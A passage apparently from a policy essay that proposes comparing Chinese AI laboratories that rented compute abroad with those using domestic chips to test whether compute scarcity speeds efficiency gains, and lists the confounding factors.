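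A useful test would compare Chinese laboratories that rented most of their compute abroad with those that used chips at home. If scarcity is essential to efficiency, the laboratories that lost the most compute should improve their methods faster over the next year or two. If scarcity mainly slows research, they should release models later and with no unusual gains in efficiency. The test requires knowing how much compute each laboratory lost. That loss depends on how many licences the United States grants and how many companies evade the rule.

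Several factors will make the results harder to interpret. American companies are making distillation more difficult, which could slow the same laboratories for a different reason. If one of these laboratories finds a better method and publishes it, the others will adopt it and the difference between the groups will disappear. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so many training runs may continue unchanged until then. Laboratories may also have begun preparing as early as August 2026, when reports appeared that BIS was investigating overseas rentals.
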